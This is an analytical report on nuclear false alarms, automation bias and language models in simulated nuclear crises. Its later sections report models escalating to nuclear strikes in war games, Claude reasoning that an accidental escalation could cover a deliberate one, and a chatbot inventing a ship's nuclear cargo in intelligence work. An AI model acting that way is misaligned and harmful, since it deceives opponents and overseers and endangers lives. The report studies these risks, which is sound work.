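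The record of routine alarms is also evidence that the safeguards worked. When one American sensor picked up a possible attack, officers held a conference to examine it. If a different kind of sensor seemed to confirm it, they held a second, more serious one. The president would join only at a third level, to decide whether to launch. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) lists between 43 and 255 first-level conferences a year from 1977 to 1983, which add up to 999. Six alarms reached the second level in those years, and none reached the third.

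Petrov's alarm looks less extreme by this measure. Barrett and colleagues place it roughly at the second level and the Norwegian research rocket of 1995 at the third, since Russian leaders explicitly considered a nuclear response to the rocket. The ranking shows how far an alarm went but not how likely it was to go further, and Petrov's may have stopped where it did only because he was on duty.

The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* questions claims to know why there has never been a thermonuclear war, since historians still disagree about what caused the First World War. That doubt applies to confident explanations based on luck as well as those based on deterrence. The American record shows that safeguards caught isolated errors in peacetime, but it provides much less evidence about how they would handle several errors during a crisis.

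### Several errors at once

In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, the Yale political scientist Paul Bracken argued that engineers can easily guard against a single fault, such as a flock of geese on a radar screen or a broken chip. Because each new layer of warning adds another check, he thought war from a single peacetime failure had become much less likely than it was 25 years earlier. He saw the danger in combinations of errors, which are too numerous for any designer to foresee them all and are more likely to cause trouble when forces are on alert.

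His main example is the night of 5 November 1956. Britain and France were attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal, Hungary was in revolt, and Moscow had just strongly warned London and Paris. American commanders in Europe then heard that unidentified jets were over Turkey, that 100 Soviet fighters were over Syria, that a British bomber had been shot down there, and that a Soviet fleet was leaving the Black Sea. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a planned exercise. A White House general reportedly feared the reports might set off NATO's war plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

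Each report had an innocent explanation, but because they arrived together, they seemed to confirm one another. The same thing happened in the radar alarm of 28 October 1962, when the satellite made the tape more believable.

Bracken also worried about how closely warning systems were tied to weapons. In 1980 the failure of a 46-cent chip led crews to prepare about 100 B-52 bombers for take-off, and the Pacific commander's airborne command post left Hawaii. In a crisis, the other side may detect such precautions and respond with its own. Something like this happened on a small scale in April 1978, when two Soviet submarines came unusually close to the American coast and the United States raised the alert at several bomber bases and dispersed the aircraft. The submarines soon withdrew. Bracken feared that at a worse moment each side would instead mistake the other's precautions for preparations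 to attack.

Warning procedures could make false alarms more dangerous in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues cite Bruce Blair's finding that American warning officers gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence about the likelihood of an attack. Any two were enough for high confidence. In a serious crisis, the intelligence would already point to an attack because of the crisis itself, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce high confidence.

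Bracken has no example of combined errors causing a nuclear war, and the Suez reports did not even lead to an attack. He argues instead from how the systems worked, and his argument is still the best reason not to be reassured by 999 peacetime alarms.

### From false alarms to a yearly probability

Barrett and colleagues estimate the risk that the United States or Russia launches missiles because of a false alarm. They multiply the yearly rate of serious false alarms by the chance that each one reaches the country's leaders and the chance that the leaders then launch. They do this separately for calm periods and crises, then add the results together with a small risk that one side mistakes nuclear terrorism for an attack by the other. If the total rate is r launches a year, the chance of at least one launch in a year is 1 − e^(−r).

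They assume that during a crisis even a first-level alarm can reach leaders if nobody explains it in time. The chance that an alarm is still unexplained at the deadline is e^(−w/y), where w is the time available and y is the average time needed to resolve an alarm. If alarms take two minutes to resolve on average, about 0.7 per cent remain unexplained after ten minutes. With only four minutes available, the figure is about 13.5 per cent, or twenty times as many. If AI speeds up war or shortens warning, it would raise this probability by reducing w, while software that resolved alarms faster would lower it by reducing y.

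The preprint's main estimate of the yearly chance of a launch has a median of 0.9 per cent and a mean of 2 per cent. The 90 per cent interval runs from 0.02 to 7 per cent, or about one launch in 5,000 years to one in 14. If leaders never believe an alarm in calm times, the median falls to 0.3 per cent.

Most of that spread comes from the scarcity of data. The model uses American false-alarm rates from 1977 to 1983 for later decades, and assumes that Russian systems behave much like American ones. It puts the chance of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis at between 0 and 6 per cent a year, with 2 per cent the most likely value.

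Nobody has launched on a false alarm, so the researchers must also estimate the chance of something that has not happened. They start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update on the cases in which nothing went wrong. After n such cases, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2). This gives one in eight after six alarms that went no further, and one in three after a single case of a leader holding back, as in 1995. Few people who study nuclear decisions would put the chance that high from one case, but the record does not rule it out.

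Under this method, halving the number of false alarms does not halve the estimated risk, because fewer alarms also mean fewer examples of people handling them safely. This effect is statistical, unlike the similar problem of crews trusting a system too much because it raises fewer alarms.

The top of the range now looks too high. At 7 per cent a year, the chance of no such launch between 1975, when the modelled systems came into use, and 2026 would be about one in forty. The researchers suspect that they overestimated some inputs, such as the chance of a crisis, but they also left out many things that could go wrong. They assume that false alarms occur independently at a steady rate, which Bracken doubted would hold in a crisis.

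The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If both countries credibly moved their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm, and the median estimate would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. That supports the case for AI that gives leaders more time, provided governments don't use the extra time to justify quicker launch plans.

### Do the Cold War cases carry over to AI?

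Caitlin Talmadge, a political scientist who studies nuclear escalation, examined three Cold War cases in *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019) and concluded that technology is sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely enough to cause it. One case was MC 48, a 1954 NATO strategy that threatened massive nuclear retaliation. *The People Behind the Guns*, a South Asian Voices review of the article, explains that NATO adopted the strategy while the technology to carry it out was still rudimentary. Policymakers became more cautious as the technology improved, whereas their threats should have grown if the technology had been determining policy.

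In a later talk, *Assessing the Role of Emerging Technologies in Wartime Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2023), Talmadge reported a preliminary finding that when new technology had contributed to escalation, the cause was usually a deliberate choice by policymakers and seldom a mistake.

This is a serious objection to the idea that AI will drag unwilling governments into war, and it fits the wider claim that governments choose to start wars. But a cause that rarely starts a war by itself can still make war more likely. If a crisis would have ended peacefully without a false report, the report helped cause the war, even though a hostile government had to act on it. Talmadge's cases also concern escalation within wars, so they don't cover a false alarm in peacetime. An article in South Asian Voices accepts her framework for India and Pakistan but argues that technology may matter more there, because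 the two countries are neighbours, deeply distrust each other and often clash along the border.

The technology has also changed. A Cold War warning system gave a narrow, testable message. If it showed five missiles on their way, either other sensors would soon detect them or they would not arrive. But a chatbot's claim about a ship's cargo can keep circulating until someone checks the original intelligence, and readers have little reason to do that when the claim is well written. Engineers could replace the 46-cent chip, but when a language model draws a wrong inference, there may be no single part to replace.

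Warning crews were also a small group who worked with the same equipment every day. From 1977 to 1983, they dealt with a first-level alarm every one and a half to eight days on average, so they had plenty of practice with false ones. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force. Many thousands of people could use AI for tasks unrelated to missile warning. Most of their mistakes will matter far less than a false missile alarm, but there will be more of them, and each new model may make errors that its users have not seen before. These users are more like the Patriot crews, who also worked with software whose faults they had not learned to recognise.

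The biggest difference may be in how easily an error could be caught. A satellite detects heat and a radar detects reflected radio waves, so sunlight on clouds is unlikely to cause a false alarm on both. The chatbot merged two kinds of intelligence into one answer, so a reader of the finished report could not easily see whether the two sources agreed or whether either supported the conclusion. A second analyst who gave the chatbot the same material might have got the same wrong answer and counted it as confirmation.

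For these reasons, Cold War false-alarm rates are little help in predicting how often AI will mislead an army. The cases are more useful for predicting how people will respond to a false report. In 1956 and 1962, a tense situation made weak evidence look strong, and there is no reason to expect a smaller effect on a well-written report from a chatbot. The American ship operation took place during a war with Iran, when a report about nuclear components would have been especially believable.

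The United States at least counted its Cold War warning system's errors, though it stopped publishing the count in the mid-1980s. CNN found that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the AI produces. Without one, the Pentagon will struggle to find out whether the mistake involving the Chinese ship was rare or whether similar mistakes went unnoticed because they did not get as far.

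## Experiments with people, war games and language models

Incidents show that people sometimes trust a machine too much, but not how often. An experiment can measure the rate because the researchers know which advice was wrong.

### Following a machine's advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to identify whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described to participants as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized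 whether the advice was correct.

People changed their answer after 23 per cent of recommendations. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most, based on how much they knew about AI, had heard about it and had used it. Horowitz and Kahn see this as an example of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. The pattern resembles Horowitz's account of overconfidence giving way to calibration, although the study did not follow the same people as they learned.

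The top of the curve is based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI. Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, because the researchers counted changes whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants had identified only about 53 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The curve therefore shows how reliance on AI varies, but it is a poor measure of automation bias.

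*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Both groups did the same task. The cadets changed their answers after 14 per cent of recommendations and the civilians after 23 per cent, though the paper's text gives lower rates for both groups, with a similar gap. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the adviser's testing made little difference to the civilians. The researchers concluded that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggested that military education could be the reason.

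It could also be that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent right when practising, against 52 per cent for the civilians, and Horowitz and Kahn had already found that people who did well in practice were less likely to change their answers. The cadets also took the test three years later than the civilians, in 2025, when many more people had used AI.

Neither experiment reproduces months of watching a system that is almost always right. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The bias may therefore be worse in a warning centre with a reliable system than in these tests.

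The opposite mistake, distrusting a system that is right, can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

### Losing a drone

Sometimes the facts of an incident are clear, and the danger is in how a government responds. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into Turkish airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

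Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether having a crew aboard changes how people respond to the loss of an aircraft. He gave teams of national security professionals a crisis in which a rival shot down an American military aircraft. He randomly assigned each team to lose either a drone or a crewed plane and kept the rest of the scenario the same. He expected the loss of a drone to cause less anger and give the teams less reason to weaken the rival's forces.

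In the war games, none of the teams that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk. But no one had actually died in the games, and the players faced no voters demanding revenge. The games also cannot show how the other side would behave. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) raised the question of whether Chinese or Russian officers would respond the same way.

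Drones may also cause more incidents, because leaders are more willing to send them. Lin-Greenberg accepts this and expects more frequent but less intense conflicts. If drones led a government to fly three times as many risky missions, with the same chance of losing an aircraft on each, but halved the chance that a loss led to escalation, escalations would still rise by half.

In RAND's 2020 war game, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. This result is compatible with Lin-Greenberg's because his drones had remote pilots, and his teams had time to decide how much the loss of a drone mattered. An autonomous weapon might return fire before anyone could make that decision.

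RAND also concluded that crewed systems might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. Military Times reported that Lin-Greenberg's players sometimes chose a B-2 bomber over a similar uncrewed aircraft because risking a crew showed resolve. Many teams asked to send both. A government that wants to look determined may therefore give up the restraint that drones make possible.

### Automating a threat on purpose

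Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that the leader of a country such as Russia could deliberately give up control by automating nuclear launches to make the country's threats believable. A threat to launch a nuclear attack on a country that can retaliate is hard to believe because carrying it out could be suicidal. A computer would not hold back for that reason unless someone had programmed it to.

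Their evidence comes from three survey experiments in Britain. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Respondents first read a vague warning, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon. In one version of this threat, people kept control of the launch, while in the other, Russia had switched on an AI system that would launch automatically if it detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. The table compares the automated version with the human-controlled one.

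| Sample | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it make people less willing to defy Russia? | Did it make an accidental launch seem more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | Yes, by 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Yes | No clear effect | Yes |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 points | No clear effect |

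The 2023 survey stated explicitly that a computer, rather than Vladimir Putin, would make the final decision. The later surveys omitted that sentence, which made them a harder test.

The MPs' answers are the most relevant and the most puzzling. MPs put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack at about 39 per cent with or without automation, yet were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters, but they tested neither explanation. Their 2026 article reports that automation made the threats more credible, which fits the public samples' answers better than the MPs'.

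Respondents in all three surveys were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed Russia's orders and, in the automated version, that the system was on. A government in a real crisis might doubt that. The surveys measured how the target of a threat would react, not whether any leader would accept the danger of making it.

Even so, the argument reveals a gap in accidental-war theory, which usually treats the danger of losing control as an unwanted side effect. Here the danger makes the threat work. Suppose Russia switched on such a system and NATO jets attacked its forces in Estonia. The nuclear launch would then be a deliberate threat carried out, not an accident. If the system mistook a flock of swans for the jets, the launch would be accidental, but a leader would have knowingly made it possible.

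Better sensors would help only with false alarms like the one caused by the swans. They might even make an automated launch system more tempting, because a leader could make the same threat with less risk of launching by mistake. Schelling looked for the crucial decision after an accident, but with an automated launch system, leaders make that decision before any accident happens.

### Language models in command

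In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, play the leaders of eight nations over 14 simulated days. The models tended to escalate, often suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear strikes.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used a version of the same game to test whether ordinary users could prevent escalation. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran the game ten times for each setting. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

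Their simplest change was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Lowering it from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent, from 6.37 to 3.33. Telling the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions, although there had been only about six across the ten original games. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 per cent.

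Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. Their results show that users can steer a model, but a careless or hawkish user could steer it towards war. They also did not measure whether the simulated nations achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand could have scored very well.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three larger models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, compete to win 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then privately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement.

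In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes. The models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but none chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against the other models, usually because it held back while they escalated. With a deadline, it won six of its eight games and used nuclear weapons in all eight. The deadline made waiting much riskier, because a side that was behind when time ran out lost for good. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 cautious until defeat looked certain, but an outsider cannot confirm that. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so other features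 of those scenarios may have contributed.

These were mostly decisions to escalate, but Payne also included accidents. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. This happened in 18 of the 21 games.

A model's action reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider campaign of limited nuclear strikes in the other, and the accident rule escalated the action to all-out war. Some of the paper's footnotes describe the two all-out wars as GPT-5.2's own choices, but the main text is clear that they were not. Both accidents happened after the model had climbed close to the top of the escalation ladder, so they support Bracken's worry about errors during a crisis more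 than the idea that an accident could start a war without one.

The models did not always try to correct an accident. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accidental escalation could provide cover for a deliberate one, since the opponent did not know the first was an accident. A human leader might think the same way, but Payne had no human players for comparison. He also did not run matching games without accidents, so the tournament cannot show how much the accidents added to escalation.

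The instructions also encouraged aggression. Some included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this when explaining why it had to press its advantage. A game that always has a winner gives players little reason to settle for a draw. The results show that these models could reason their way to using nuclear weapons, but they are a poor guide to how often a model would do so elsewhere. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about defending an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

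### Language models as advisers

Payne says that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions. The models are more likely to influence the people who do, by drafting assessments and options. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) come closer to this role by asking models to recommend a course of action.

Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them crises involving a nuclear-armed state. In these crises, a model had three options: to avoid escalating, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country was making the decision. In some versions they added that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. They asked eight American and Chinese models every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

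In the crises, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. No model recommended nuclear use in as many as 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never recommended it.

Part of the gap between that result and Payne's 20 games out of 21 comes from counting answers in one study and games in the other. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in about 47 per cent of games. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's competitive set-up and differences between models, although GPT-5.2 took part in both studies.

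In an adviser, inconsistency may be a bigger problem than aggression. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another. An officer who asked only once would not see this inconsistency.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly would reveal the problem but not solve it. Gemini was the most consistent model in crises and also recommended nuclear use most often. The researchers ran every model at a temperature of 1, the setting at which Elbaum and Panter got the most varied results, so a lower setting might give steadier answers, though not necessarily better ones.

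The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the added sentences about survival and a strategic nuclear strike did. Models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. Adding the sentences clearly raised the share of nuclear recommendations for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between countries bias, because nuclear policies differ and Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use. The differences could still be dangerous if an American analyst used a model to interpret an ambiguous North Korean move, though the benchmark did not test that.

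Models that were cautious in a crisis were not necessarily cautious on other nuclear questions. Claude was one of the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Every model almost always advised against building nuclear weapons.

The fixed choices probably made some models look less cooperative than they were. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, each time to propose cooperation with conditions. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison. Experts might recommend nuclear threats more often than GLM or less often than ERNIE.

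### False alarms and restraint

The aircraft experiments are the most relevant to false alarms, because they test whether a person will accept a machine's mistaken identification. Payne's accidents involve a related problem, in which an opponent had to interpret an action that nobody had intended. But his models were already in a crisis, and the action had really happened.

Lin-Greenberg's war games, RAND's game and most of the language-model results bear on restraint. RAND's game also suggests how speed could take away the chance to show restraint. The British surveys mainly concern a government's motive for automating its weapons, and the benchmark's questions about arms control and building nuclear weapons concern longer-term policy. Neither is much evidence of how a leader would handle a false alarm.

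A model's restraint is also weak evidence that its facts are right. In the Chinese ship incident, the chatbot was wrong about the cargo. The benchmark supplies the facts and tests only what the model recommends, so a model could recommend peace in every scenario and still invent a nuclear cargo when an analyst asked what was on a ship.
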